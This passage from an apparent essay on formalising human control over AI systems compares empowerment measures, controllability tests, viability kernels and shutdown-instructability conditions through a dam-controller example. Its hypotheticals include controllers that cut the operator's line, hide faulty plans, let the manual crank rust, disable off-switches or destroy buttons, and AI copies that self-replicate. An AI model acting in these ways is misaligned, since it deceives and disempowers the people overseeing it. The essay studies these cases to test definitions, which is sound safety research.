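The drought and the cut line both score 0 on the flow, but the controller has taken something from the operator only in the second case. Distinguishing them requires the score she would have had if the controller had behaved otherwise. Her loss is that score minus her actual score. With an obedient controller, she would have had 2 bits with the line intact and 0 in the drought, so her loss is 2 bits when the line is cut and 0 in the drought.

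Research on side effects ran into the choice of baseline some years earlier. Its aim was to stop an AI system from breaking things that its instructions don't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined a penalty for moving to state s when the baseline state is s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0), summed over all states x.

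R(s; x) is how reachable state x is from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1, and |S| is the number of states. If an action jams a gate with four positions, three of the positions become unreachable and the penalty is ¾. Turner and colleagues' method, *attainable utility preservation*, replaces states with a set of reward functions and penalises any change in how well the AI system could do on each of them.

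Both groups found that an obvious baseline can give an AI system a reason to do something strange. One such baseline is the state in which the system started. Krakovna's team tested this baseline with a sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the dish, the starting state can never be reached again, so the AI system has a reason to take the dish away. Similarly, a dam controller that had to preserve the operator's springtime options would hoard water against the summer drought, regardless of what the valley needed.

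Another option is to compare the present with a world in which the AI system had never acted. Suppose a vase will fall off the belt and break, and the system earns a reward for rescuing it. The system then has a reason to put the vase back on the belt, because it would have been broken in the comparison world. Both teams settled on comparing each action with doing nothing at that step. This removes both incentives but can miss delayed effects. In an example from Turner and colleagues, an AI system disables its off-switch shortly before it would have been shut down. The one-step comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with being off for good would give 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their default γ of 0.996. The simple version of their method failed this test, and they recommend simulating both branches several steps ahead.

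If the controller let the crank rust by not oiling it, comparing its behaviour with doing nothing shows no loss, because doing nothing is what it did. Comparing with a dam that never had a controller does show a loss, because the staff would have oiled a crank they depended on. But that baseline fails for a dam too complicated to run by hand, because the operator would have had 0 bits without a controller, and so nothing the controller did could count as a loss. The most workable baseline is probably an explicit reference policy, here a controller that obeys orders and maintains the crank. The specification's author then has to write part of the definition of good behaviour by hand.

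These earlier methods also fall short as measures of human control, because they measure what the AI system can still reach or achieve, not what people can. A controller that cuts the operator's line but keeps the gate in perfect order can still reach all four positions, so it receives no penalty for cutting the line. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses the method for another purpose. It generalises Turner's penalty and adjusts its strength during operation to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run.

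### Experiments with a bystander

The most direct experiments on losing empowerment to an AI system concern a bystander the system was never meant to serve. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) places a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an AI assistant on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk towards a goal square, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error to help the user, and the bystander plays no part in its training. It is trained either to raise the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps or to infer the user's goal and act on it.

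The researchers say the assistant disempowers the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four sets of abilities.

| What the assistant can do | Share of layouts with disempowerment: trained on the user's empowerment | Trained on the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
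| push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| move any box | 31% | 58% |
| move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any fall, however small. If an assistant made no systematic difference, estimation errors alone could produce a fall in about half the layouts, so the rates near 50% are weak evidence of harm, while the 96% rate is much stronger evidence. In those runs the assistant froze the bystander whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang's team suspect that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander as noise, while one trained on empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random and gains little by freezing it. The gap between the two kinds of training was statistically significant only for the two more capable assistants.

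In one layout the bystander started out trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant learned to leave the box there because the user never needed that corner. This counts as disempowerment only because the reference assistant moves boxes at random and sometimes frees the bystander. If the reference assistant did nothing, there would be no measured loss, as with the unoiled crank.

The team also tried training the assistant on the sum of both people's empowerment. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost out and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached noticeably fewer goals. A plain sum still lets a large gain for the user outweigh the loss of the bystander's last option. Heitzig and Potham's formula would prevent this for two people, but their own 2025 experiment had only one. In all five training runs,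 a robot with no information about that person's goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of the way.

### Counting the policies people can install

All the measures so far concern the river or the grid. A variant called *policy-modification corrigibility* applies the same mathematics to the AI system itself. Corrigibility is an AI system's openness to correction by people, and the variant measures how many bits of influence they have over the policy it will follow later:

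max over p(π_H) of I(π_H; π_A at a later time n), given the present state and the AI system's present policy.

The signal sent is now the person's whole policy, chosen from those she could think of and carry out, and the signal received is the AI system's policy at time n. With working controls, the operator can leave the controller running or switch it off with STOP, so there are two possible later policies and she has 1 bit of control. If she could also load any of 15 other programs, there would be 17 possible policies and she would have about 4.1 bits. Ordering a different gate position doesn't add another possible policy, because the controller's policy is to obey her whichever position she names.

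This variant handles the drought without a baseline. The operator can't change the flow, but STOP still works, so she keeps her 1 bit. She has 0 bits when the line is cut. The variant also fits the European Commission's wording about directing, modifying or shutting down a model better than any measure of the river would.

However, this formula has the weaknesses of a channel capacity. If the controller always installed the opposite of the program she asked for, she would still get the full score, because each request would produce a different policy. The formula also leaves out any harm that comes with a correction, so a controller that floods the town just before it obeys STOP gets the same score as one that simply switches off.

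### The measures on the test cases

The table gives the scores for six of the cases, again using the flow an hour later and the four goals. The score for the slow hand-over applies if the controller still obeys the staff on the last day.

| Case | Are people in control? | Empowerment | Goal-based power | Policy modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working controls | yes | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Cut line, gate held at 2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
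| Costly stop | no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Right guess | probably not | 0 or 2 | 0 or 2 | 0 |
| Slow hand-over, last day | no | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Drought | yes | 0 | 0 | 1 |

False reports and changed wishes raise problems of their own, which belong with the discussion of manipulated choices.

**Trivial outcomes.** Suppose the control panel has a lamp that the operator can set to green or blue. If the lamp is part of the state, she can reach eight outcomes instead of four, and her empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3. A controller could then take the gate away from her, give her a lamp with four colours, and leave her with the original 2 bits. Klyubin and his co-authors accepted this for their purposes. They count an agent as more empowered if it can produce a flash in the dark and see it, whether or not the flash is useful.

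Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that the effect has no upper limit. In their worked example, a person has four goals and three time steps. Under one policy, the AI system blocks all four goals but lets her flip one of seven useless switches, or none, at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events, so her empowerment is 9 bits. Under the other policy, the switches don't work, but she can reach any goal at any step. That makes 13 possible courses of events (four goals at three possible times, plus never reaching one), so her empowerment is 3.70 bits. An AI system that maximised her empowerment would choose the first policy, which blocks all her goals.

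The main advantage of goal-based power is that it ignores the lamp as long as no goal on the list involves the lamp. But someone has to write the list. Heitzig and Potham hope to extract it from large language models, and they admit that the list can distort the score, because some goals come in many more variations than others. For example, splitting "the meadow stays dry" into ten slightly different goals makes it count ten times. They suggest making every state of the model a goal instead, so that nobody has to choose, but in the dam example this would make the lamp affect the score again. A judgement about which outcomes matter seems unavoidable, and the person who writes the specification is a better candidate to make it than the AI system whose behaviour the score is supposed to constrain.

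The controller ignores the operator's orders but correctly guesses where she wants the gate and sets it there. If the input is her orders, she has 0 bits, because they change nothing. If the input is her wishes, as shown by her diary and habits, she has 2 bits, because four different wishes produce four different flows. The second reading captures Pettit's condition that she should get what she wants because she wants it, but the 2 bits don't reflect that she cannot step in. Counting only deliberate orders is therefore safer for a control predicate.

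**Power that depends on the controller.** Costly stop and the slow hand-over get the maximum score because the measures are computed under the controller's present policy. The operator can get any flow she likes while the controller obeys, but she may lose that ability when she has to do without it. If the verifier computes her score in the state that follows a STOP order, she gets 2 bits with a working crank and 0 with a rusted one. The same calculation gives the staff 2 bits on the first day of the hand-over and 0 on the last.

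Heitzig and Potham suggest a milder correction: including in the model some chance that the AI system breaks down or turns against people. A small chance has little effect on the immediate score. If the controller fails in 10% of hours and leaves the gate where it was, staff who can no longer work the crank still have 1.78 bits, because the controller does what they ask the rest of the time. A specification meant to rule out loss of control should therefore report the score without the controller separately rather than average it in.

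Their analysis of two buttons gives another reason to do so. A robot that maximises human power can enable or disable a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. In one example, a person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot disables the destroy button unless the person is very unlikely to press it, because destroying the robot would permanently reduce the person's power by 10 bits. It leaves the pause button enabled only if it expects the person to pause it in fewer than about one step in eleven. The robot is following its objective correctly, and people do have more power by this measure, but only as long as the robot that disabled the button keeps helping them.

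## Measuring control by the ability to steer key variables

Control engineers start with the variables that matter, such as a water level or an aircraft's speed, and ask whether someone's inputs can steer them. This avoids a problem with counting options, which can treat a coloured lamp and a floodgate alike. A control predicate based on steering would be true if people can steer every variable on a list of important ones. However, someone has to choose the list, and "steer" has several meanings that lead to different conclusions about whether people have control.

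### The rank test

A system is *controllable* if suitable inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. For linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the inputs, the engineer Rudolf Kalman found a simple test in the 1960s. Suppose the dam has an upper reservoir that feeds a lower one. Let x₁ and x₂ be their levels relative to normal, and let u be the change that the operator makes to the upper level each hour. The lower reservoir gains as much per hour as the upper one stands above normal:

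x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = x₁ + x₂

In matrix form this is x′ = Ax + Bu, with A = [[1, 0], [1, 1]] and B = (1, 0). B is the immediate effect of a unit order, and AB = (1, 1) is its effect an hour later, when it has also reached the lower reservoir. A system with n variables is controllable if and only if the matrix with columns B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B has rank n, that is, n of its columns are linearly independent. Here the rank is 2, so the operator can steer both levels with one gate. She can raise the lower reservoir by 3 and leave the upper one where it was by ordering +3 and then −3. If someone cuts the link between the reservoirs, the second row of A becomes (0, 1) and AB becomes (1, 0), the same as B. The rank falls to 1, and she can no longer affect the lower reservoir.

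The test only gives a yes or a no, as *Optimal Sensor and Actuator Placement in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2013) points out. If the link let through a millionth of its usual flow, the rank would still be 2, but she would have to raise the upper reservoir by 3 million to raise the lower one by 3 in two hours. *Networkcontrology* (Motter, 2015) warns that large networks with few inputs can pass the test and still be uncontrollable in practice, because calculating the inputs fails numerically.

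Motter also shows that a small change can require a long detour. Suppose the upper reservoir is 2 above normal, and the operator wants to end with the lower one 0.1 below its present level and the upper one unchanged. The lower level keeps rising as long as the upper one is above normal, so she has to lower the upper reservoir from 2 to −2.1 and then raise it back to 2. If the town draws its drinking water from an intake at −1, it loses its supply on the way. Controllability also doesn't mean that she can keep the levels where she put them. She can bring the upper level to 1 and the lower to 3, but an hour later the lower one will be at 4.

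### Steering against an opponent

The rank test also doesn't account for opposition to the operator. Suppose she can move a single level by up to 1 per step and wants to raise it by 3. She needs three steps if the controller does nothing. If the controller can push back by 0.5 per step, she gains 0.5 per step and needs six. If it can push back by 2, the level falls by 1 per step even when she pushes as hard as she can, so she cannot force it to rise. The rank is 1 in all three cases.

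Something similar happened on the International Space Station. After the Nauka module docked, a software failure fired its thrusters by mistake, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters pushed the opposite way until Nauka ran out of fuel. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) gives a test for such cases. It assumes that the faulty actuators (the parts that act on the system, such as thrusters or gates) may push against the operator at full strength. It subtracts what she needs to cancel the worst push from the inputs she still has, then tests whether she can steer the system with what is left. In the example, a push of 0.5 shrinks her range from between −1 and 1 to between −0.5 and 0.5. A push of 1 leaves only the value 0, so she can hold the level but not move it, and she cannot fully cancel a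 push of 2.

Because inputs have limits, full rank for the remaining inputs does not guarantee that the operator can reach every target. For that guarantee, the system must also neither diverge nor settle when it receives no input. Bouvier and Ornik note that most systems fail this condition, so they also compute which targets she can still reach.

*Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (2021) introduced a ratio that measures the effect of losing control of actuators to damage or a hostile takeover. The ratio divides the time a task takes when every actuator obeys by the time it takes against the worst push from the lost actuators. For example, if the operator can raise a variable by 1 per step and the controller can add or subtract 0.5, a rise of 3 takes two steps with an obedient controller and six against the worst push, a ratio of one third. The ratio could serve as a graded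 measure of control, with an obedient controller as the baseline.

For non-linear systems, the standard tool is worst-case reachability, which the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains. The method starts from a target set and works backwards to find every state from which one player can force the system into that set, whatever the other player does. People are the forcing player when the target is good, and the AI system is when the target is bad. For a bad target, the result is the set of states from which the AI system can cause the harm despite the best human response. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a combined version, in which the system must reach a good set by a deadline and stay out of a bad set until then. If the bad set included states where the drinking-water intake is empty,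 this version would rule out the operator's detour.

Whether the operator can keep a variable within bounds can depend on which side sees the other's move before acting. Suppose the operator and the controller can each push the water level up or down by up to 1, and the operator must keep it within 0.5 of normal. She can cancel each of the controller's pushes if she sees it in time, but if she has to move first, the controller can take the level out of bounds with a single push. Bouvier and Ornik let the operator respond to the controller's move, assuming that sensors monitor every actuator. Bansal and colleagues instead let the opponent respond to the operator's current move, and *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) does the same while ruling out any foresight of her later moves. A dam controller reads the operator's orders before it acts, so a safety proof should let the controller respond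 to her move.

Treating the controller as an opponent gives the right result for Costly stop and for the last day of the slow hand-over, which the option measures got wrong. This works because the operator cannot force anything without the controller's cooperation. But the method does not detect false reports, because its standard form lets the operator respond to the true state.

The test also raises false alarms. A controller that can move the gate more strongly than the operator fails even if it always obeys her, and people often install machines because they are stronger or faster. One fix is to limit the opponent in the model to pushes that the controller can physically make, and to build the dam so that these are small. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) looks for the least redundancy that keeps a system steerable after the operator loses control of some actuators.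 If two equal gates act on one water level and an attacker seizes one, the operator can only hold the level, but with a third gate she can still move it.

### Keeping a variable within bounds

People often need only to keep a variable within safe limits, not bring it to an exact value. The *viability kernel* of a set of acceptable states contains every state from which some course of action keeps the system in that set forever. A state outside the kernel may look harmless, because some states are not failures themselves but inevitably lead to failure (*Viability of Future Actions*, 2025).

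In the two-reservoir example, suppose the town floods if the lower level goes above 10, and the operator can change the upper level by at most 1 per hour. If the upper level is 3, the lower one will gain another 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 even if she lowers the upper one as fast as she can. She can prevent a flood if the lower level is now 4, but not if it is 5, although the town is still dry and the water has 5 units left to rise. For whole numbers from 0 upwards, the condition is

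x₂ + x₁(x₁ + 1)/2 ≤ 10.

A controller that can raise the upper level by 0.5 per hour halves how fast she can lower it. The lower reservoir then gains 10.5, so the town will flood even if the lower level is normal. When there is an opponent, the set of safe states is called the *discriminating kernel*, which *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (2023) defines as the states from which, for every possible disturbance, some input keeps the system acceptable.

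Once someone has computed a kernel, a verifier can check a state against it much as it would compare a temperature with a limit. However, this check ignores the controller's actual policy. If STOP runs through the software, a program that carries out the command gets the same result as one that ignores it, because the calculation assumes the worst program in both cases.

Computing two kernels can distinguish the drought from the cut line. The first treats only the river as the operator's opponent, and the second adds the controller. If a state is in the first kernel but not the second, the controller can take away the operator's power to stay within bounds. In a drought, the state lies outside both kernels if the bounds require enough water for irrigation, so the controller has not taken that power from her.

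### Ashby's law of requisite variety

In 1956, the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published a simpler condition for staying within bounds, the *law of requisite variety*. Under this law, a regulator needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces. Suppose a storm brings 0 to 7 whole units of water, and the gate can release 0 to 3. With eight possible storms and four responses, the operator cannot reduce the number of possible final levels below 8 ÷ 4 = 2. In bits, the storms have 3 bits of variety and her responses have 2, so at least 1 bit remains in the final level. Her empowerment of 2 bits is therefore also a limit on the variety she can remove.

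Satisfying the law is necessary for control but not sufficient. If the town tolerates final levels of 0 and 1, the law is satisfied, since 4 × 2 = 8. But a storm of 7 units still leaves a level of 4 with the gate fully open. A kernel calculation detects this failure because it checks whether a suitable response exists for each storm.

Chin and colleagues make requisite variety one of their four conditions for control. They also distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. Ashby's law concerns what it will do. For example, a heater that its owner has capped to save fuel may fail in a blizzard that it could have handled at full power. Control also depends on speed. If the operator gives one order per hour, a controller that can push the level by 0.5 every minute can move it by 30 before her next order.

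Many small disturbances can also overwhelm a system that could handle any one of them. Chin and colleagues give the example of a company receiving a thousand freedom-of-information requests at once. Testing important variables one at a time can therefore be misleading. Suppose a town's emergency crew can correct 1 unit of disturbance per hour, and an AI system can disturb each of five services by 0.5 units per hour. The crew can protect any one service, but protecting all five would require correcting 2.5 units per hour.

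### A list for a whole society

For a whole society, the key areas might include energy, food, communications, weapons and computing. Each needs at least one measurable variable, though no variable measures an area completely.

| Domain | A possible variable | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | share of demand that the grid meets | who can cut off whom |
| Food | days of supply in store | whether the food reaches everyone |
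| Communications | share of people who can contact one another | whether anyone alters the messages |
| Weapons | number that can fire without a human order | weapons that nobody has declared |
| Computing | share of large data centres that people can switch off by hand | AI systems running elsewhere |

Existing lists have little in common, partly because they serve different purposes. Chin and colleagues suggest studying control in technology, politics, law, state finances, markets, science and morals. Barrett and colleagues give nuclear command, power grids and financial systems as examples of critical systems. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch and colleagues, 2017) applies viability theory to a small world model with three variables: carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge about renewable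 energy. The economy, in one form or another, is the only item on all three lists.

The bounds that Kittel's team chose suggest who should draw up such a list. Their upper limit on carbon comes from research on planetary boundaries, and their lower limit on economic output represents a social minimum. Scientists can estimate how much carbon is dangerous, but they have no special authority to decide how poor a society may become. A legislature with expert advice is therefore better suited to the task than a panel of engineers. It is also better suited than the AI system's developer, who has a reason to leave out variables that are expensive to protect. Governments have their own interests too, and one might list its ability to monitor its citizens.

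People must also be able to change the list, since control includes the power to set new goals. The list must therefore include the procedure for amending it. Otherwise an AI system could keep every listed variable within bounds while preventing anyone from adding another.

Even a carefully written list of key variables is likely to be incomplete. If 20 things matter and each has an independent 95% chance of being included, the chance that all of them are included is about 36%. An AI system that only has to satisfy the list has no reason to protect anything the list omits, and may gain by sacrificing it. If the list for the dam includes the flow and the STOP line but not the crank, a controller can save money by letting the crank rust.

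The hazard analysis that Barrett and colleagues use offers a partial remedy. It first names the real-world outcomes to prevent, then looks for system states that could lead to them. A list of key variables could likewise name only ends, such as enough food. If the model includes the fuel, fertiliser and roads that the food supply depends on, a state without fuel falls outside the kernel because it leads to hunger. A short list of ends is easier to agree on, but the model then has to include every route to hunger. Listing weapons and computing, which matter mostly as means, guards against routes that the model leaves out.

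Variables that grow by themselves need to be limited especially early. Suppose an unauthorised AI program doubles its number of copies every day, and people can then delete 1,000. If it starts with 900 copies, the number falls to 800, 600, 200 and then 0. If it starts with 1,100, the number rises to 1,200, 1,400, 1,800 and keeps growing without limit. The edge of the kernel is at 1,000 copies, but the rank test gives the same result for 900 copies as for 900 million.

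Computing a kernel for a whole society would be hard. Bansal and colleagues explain that the traditional method covers the state space with a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 100 values per variable, three variables need a million grid points, and ten variables (two for each of the five domains) need 10²⁰. Splitting a system into smaller parts can help. Published examples are often small. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Viability Analysis of Constrained Waste-to-Energy Systems under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2025), for example, analyses a system with three variables. Data are another obstacle. Liu and Barabási write in *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) that predicting a system requires an accurate map of its connections, the laws of its behaviour and precise parameters, and that we lack some of these for most complex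 systems.

A list of key variables leaves out the coloured lamp, which empowerment counts, but it also misses anything important that people forgot to include. It can set a separate requirement for each variable, so that better communications never make up for a lost food supply. Measuring empowerment over only the listed variables would exclude the lamp but still miss anything important left off the list.

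### Whether control requires steering

Full controllability is too strong a requirement for a society, because it would require people to be able to cause a famine as well as prevent one. Motter similarly argues that, for networks in general, it rarely makes sense to ask whether one can reach arbitrary states, since many of them would stop the system from functioning. Barrett and colleagues follow a school of safety engineering in which control is lost when a system leaves its safety constraints. On this view, people only need to be able to keep variables out of bad regions.

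A formula for human control has to test whether people can keep the key variables within bounds whatever the AI system does. If it only tests whether the variables stay within bounds under the AI system's actual policy, a dam controller that ignores every order but never lets the valley flood would pass. So would a well-run zoo, with the animals in the role of people and the keepers in the role of the AI system. The zoo fails the stronger test because the animals could do nothing if the keepers stopped feeding them.

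People with this power may still have no real choice. When the upper reservoir is at 3 and the lower one at 4, the operator can prevent a flood only by lowering the upper level at full speed for three hours. Any other order takes the system out of the kernel. When both levels are normal, every order she can give is safe. A formula for control could therefore also count the safe actions, which *Viability of Future Actions* defines as those that preserve viability.

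Kittel and colleagues classify states by how much management they need. In a *shelter*, things stay acceptable without management. In a *lake*, people can either manage forever or pass through an unacceptable state to reach a shelter. In a *backwater*, they can manage forever but never reach a shelter. From a *trench*, they can never return to an acceptable state. If the controller's work counts as management, Costly stop is a lake. The town stays dry while the controller runs, but to get a dam that works without the controller, it must go through a flood and then repair the crank. If nobody could repair the crank, Costly stop would be a backwater.

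A reasonable compromise is to require steering within a safe range. For example, the operator might need to be able to bring the lower reservoir to any level within 2 of normal within a day, without letting it go above 10, whatever pushes the controller makes. Starting from normal levels, she can do this in four hours if the controller can change the upper level by up to 0.5 per hour and she sees each push in time, but she cannot do it at all if the controller can change that level by up to 2 per hour.

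The range can be wider for some variables than for others. For the number of weapons that fire without a human order, people only need to be able to keep it at zero, because nobody needs the power to increase it. The range for laws must be much wider, because people who could only block the worst laws, and never pass their own, would not be governing themselves.

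## Testing control by intervening on human decisions

A worst-case test of steering gives the same result for an obedient dam controller and a disobedient one if the same machine can run both. A verifier that knows which policy is installed can distinguish them by inserting an order into the model, whether or not the operator would ever give it, and computing what happens next. If the order is STOP, Monday's obedient controller switches off and Tuesday's disobedient one keeps running, even though the logs from the two days are identical.

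### Observing an order and setting one

The *structural causal influence model* is suitable for such tests. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adapted it from earlier work to study what AI systems have incentives to do. Each ordinary variable has a *mechanism*, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a random term that stands for everything the model leaves out. A decision variable has no mechanism until someone chooses a policy, which becomes its mechanism. Utility variables measure how well things go. No variable can cause itself, even indirectly, so a computer can draw the random terms and apply the mechanisms in order to compute every variable.

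An *intervention*, written do(X = x), replaces the mechanism of X with the constant x. Every other mechanism stays the same, so the change affects whatever X causes, but X no longer depends on its usual causes. A *soft intervention* uses another function instead of a constant, such as one that makes the operator send STOP whenever the dial goes above 2.

The probability of shutdown can be very different when the verifier sets an order than when it only observes one. Suppose the line to the controller is cut, but the controller has a lightning guard that switches it off in storms, which occur in 10% of hours. The operator also sends STOP in every storm and at no other time. In the logs, a shutdown follows every STOP, so the observed probability of shutdown given STOP is 100%. If the verifier sets the order to STOP regardless of the weather, the controller shuts down in only 10% of hours, because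 the storms cause both her orders and the shutdowns, and her orders have no effect. On Tuesday she never sent a STOP, so the observed probability is undefined, but the intervention still has a definite result.

A test of human control intervenes on a *human decision node*, a variable that represents a person's choice. Everitt and colleagues define a minimal test, in which a policy *responds* to a variable if at least one intervention on that variable changes the policy's decision for at least one setting of the random terms. A diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects is sometimes enough to show that a policy cannot respond. With the line cut, no chain of arrows leads from the operator's order to the controller's decision, so the controller cannot respond to her order, whatever numbers the model uses. But passing the test is not enough to establish control, because a controller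 that complies with only one STOP order in a thousand also passes.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use these models to define a much stronger condition. Their *shutdown problem* contains a chain of five variables, possibly with others in between:

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U

At the dam, D₁ is what the controller does before the operator gives her order, such as sending a report. H is her order, with H = 0 for STOP. D₂ is the controller's decision whether to comply. S is 0 if the controller and any other AI systems it has set up have shut down, and U is how well things go for the operator. Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can represent a controller that tries to comply but can't, because it has already handed its work to a program that doesn't respond to orders. It can also represent a STOP order that cuts the power whatever the controller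 decides.

H has a mechanism in this model, because the person's behaviour is part of the AI system's surroundings. She doesn't have to be rational. The definition has three conditions, in which U_{S=0} is the value that U would have if the system were shut down:

- *Obedience*: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If she sends STOP, the system certainly shuts down.
- *Vigilance*: if E[U | what she knows] < E[U_{S=0} | what she knows], then H = 0. She sends STOP whenever, as far as she can tell, letting the system run would be worse on average.
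- *Caution*: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down does no harm on average.

Carey and Everitt call a policy *shutdown instructable* if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person is vigilant. They also define a weaker version, in which the system only has to comply with the STOP orders that actually occur. The lightning guard passes this weaker test of obedience, and so does Tuesday's controller, which never received a STOP order. Both fail the stronger version, which tests obedience under do(H = 0).

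Vigilance is judged relative to the information a person has, so someone who knows little can still be vigilant, for example by always sending STOP. A vigilant person may stop the system more often than necessary, but not less often. Shutdown instructability therefore depends on both the AI system and the particular person, and the same system can satisfy it with a wary operator but fail with a trusting one.

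Without the caution condition, an AI system could satisfy the other two by making itself so indispensable that a vigilant person would never want to stop it. Zero stands for a neutral level of utility, which the modeler has to choose.

The main theorem states that any shutdown instructable policy is *beneficial*, meaning that E[U] ≥ 0. The proof has two cases. If the person sends STOP, obedience ensures that the system shuts down, so her utility is exactly what stopping gives. If she doesn't, vigilance ensures that running is at least as good as stopping, given what she knows. Averaged over all the situations she might face, her utility is therefore at least E[U_{S=0}], which is at least 0 by caution.

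"Beneficial" is a modest guarantee, because it only requires that the average not be negative. A system can also be beneficial without being under human control. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proves that an AI system can be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, and still do harm, and that it can do good while resisting correction. The theorem avoids the problem of a correctable system doing harm by assuming that the person stops the system when she should.

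### Hidden faults and costly stops

Suppose the dam controller draws up a plan for the gate each morning, and the operator either lets it run or sends STOP. Running a sound plan is worth +1, running a faulty one is worth −10, and stopping is worth 0. The controller knows which plans are faulty. If it tells her, she stops those and runs the rest, but if it hides the faults, she has to treat every plan alike.

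| Situation | She runs every plan | She stops every plan | She sees the faults and chooses the better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of plans faulty | +0.45 | 0 | +0.95 |
| 20% of plans faulty | −1.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| 20% faulty, and stopping costs 5 | −1.2 | −5 | −0.2 |

At a fault rate of 20%, an operator who runs every plan without knowing which ones are faulty loses 1.2 per plan on average. She is not vigilant, so a controller that hides faults from her fails the definition. But if she is wary enough to stop every plan, the same controller meets all three conditions. She is safe, though she misses the average gain of 0.8 per plan that she would have had with an honest controller.

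The result is worse when 5% of plans are faulty. Running every plan without knowing which are faulty has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = +0.45 per plan, so a vigilant operator has no reason to send STOP. The controller obeys, stopping is harmless, and all three conditions hold, even though the controller deceives her about every faulty plan. The deception lowers her expected payoff from 0.95 to 0.45 per plan. Running every plan and stopping every plan are equally good when one plan in eleven, or about 9%, is faulty. If faults are rarer than that, a controller can hide all of them from an operator who runs every plan and still count as shutdown instructable.

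The definition thus misclassifies False reports when faults are rare. Everitt and colleagues provide a quantity that would reveal the deception, the *value of information*. It is the difference between the best result a decision-maker can get with an observation and the best result without it. For the operator, knowing about the faults is worth 0.5 when the fault rate is 5% and 0.8 when it is 20%, with a maximum of about 0.91 at the break-even rate of 9%. A specification could forbid the controller from withholding any information worth more than some small amount to her. This is stricter than vigilance, which only requires that she act sensibly on what she has been told.

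Now suppose the crank is rusted, so that stopping gives a utility of −5 instead of 0. An operator who can't see the faults will let the plans run even when 20% are faulty, because −1.2 is better than −5. Running them remains the better choice until the fault rate exceeds 6 in 11, or about 55%. She is vigilant and the controller obeys, but both of her options have negative expected utility. Only the caution condition fails, since E[U_{S=0}] is −5. Even an operator who could see every fault would lose 0.2 per plan on average.

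Caution is also insufficient, because it averages over situations. Suppose stopping a sound plan is worth +1 and stopping a faulty one is worth −4. If 20% of plans are faulty, the average is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0, so the controller is cautious, although STOP does harm in every case where she needs it. The remedy is to require that stopping be harmless in each situation she may face.

The choice of zero also matters. If a storm would damage the town even with the best operator at the crank, every controller counts as incautious when zero is set at normal weather. The sensible zero is what the town could expect from a dam in good repair that its staff run themselves, which is the same kind of baseline that the measures of lost options needed. With this zero, and with H as the result of the vote for the captured board, the nine test cases come out as follows.

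| Case | People in control? | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working controls | yes | met | met | met |
| Cut line | no | **fails** | depends on her | met if the crank works |
| False reports | no | met | fails only if she runs plans that are bad on average | met |
| Changed wishes | probably not | met | met, judged by her present wishes | met |
| Costly stop | no | met | met | **fails** |
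| Right guess | probably not | **fails** | met | met if the crank works |
| Slow hand-over, last day | no | met | met | **fails** |
| Drought | yes | met | met | met |
| Captured board | no, once two members are won over | met | **fails** if a needed STOP doesn't pass | met |

These results are better than those of the option measures, which gave Costly stop and the last day of the hand-over the maximum score. The definition also doesn't need a worst-case opponent, so a controller doesn't fail it merely for being stronger than the operator. The definition still gets False reports wrong when faults are rare. It also gets Changed wishes wrong if the operator is thought to have lost control there.

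### When people change their minds

A system may produce a good result under the operator's present values by luck. Carey and Everitt therefore ask whether it would still serve her if her values changed. They credit the idea to Turner, who called it *non-obstruction* and regarded it as an underlying reason for wanting AI systems to be corrigible.

Their version uses soft interventions. The verifier replaces the mechanism for U with a new utility function and the mechanism for H with the matching behaviour. For example, a user who used to dislike a chatbot comes to enjoy it and no longer asks it to stop. A policy is non-obstructive for a list of such changes if E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] after each one, meaning that having the system is at least as good for the user as shutting it down.

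Their theorem is that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if the human is still vigilant after it wherever she was vigilant before. The argument that obedience and vigilance imply non-obstruction is the same as the one for benefit, without its last step. Obedience and vigilance still hold after the change, so she gets at least what stopping would give.

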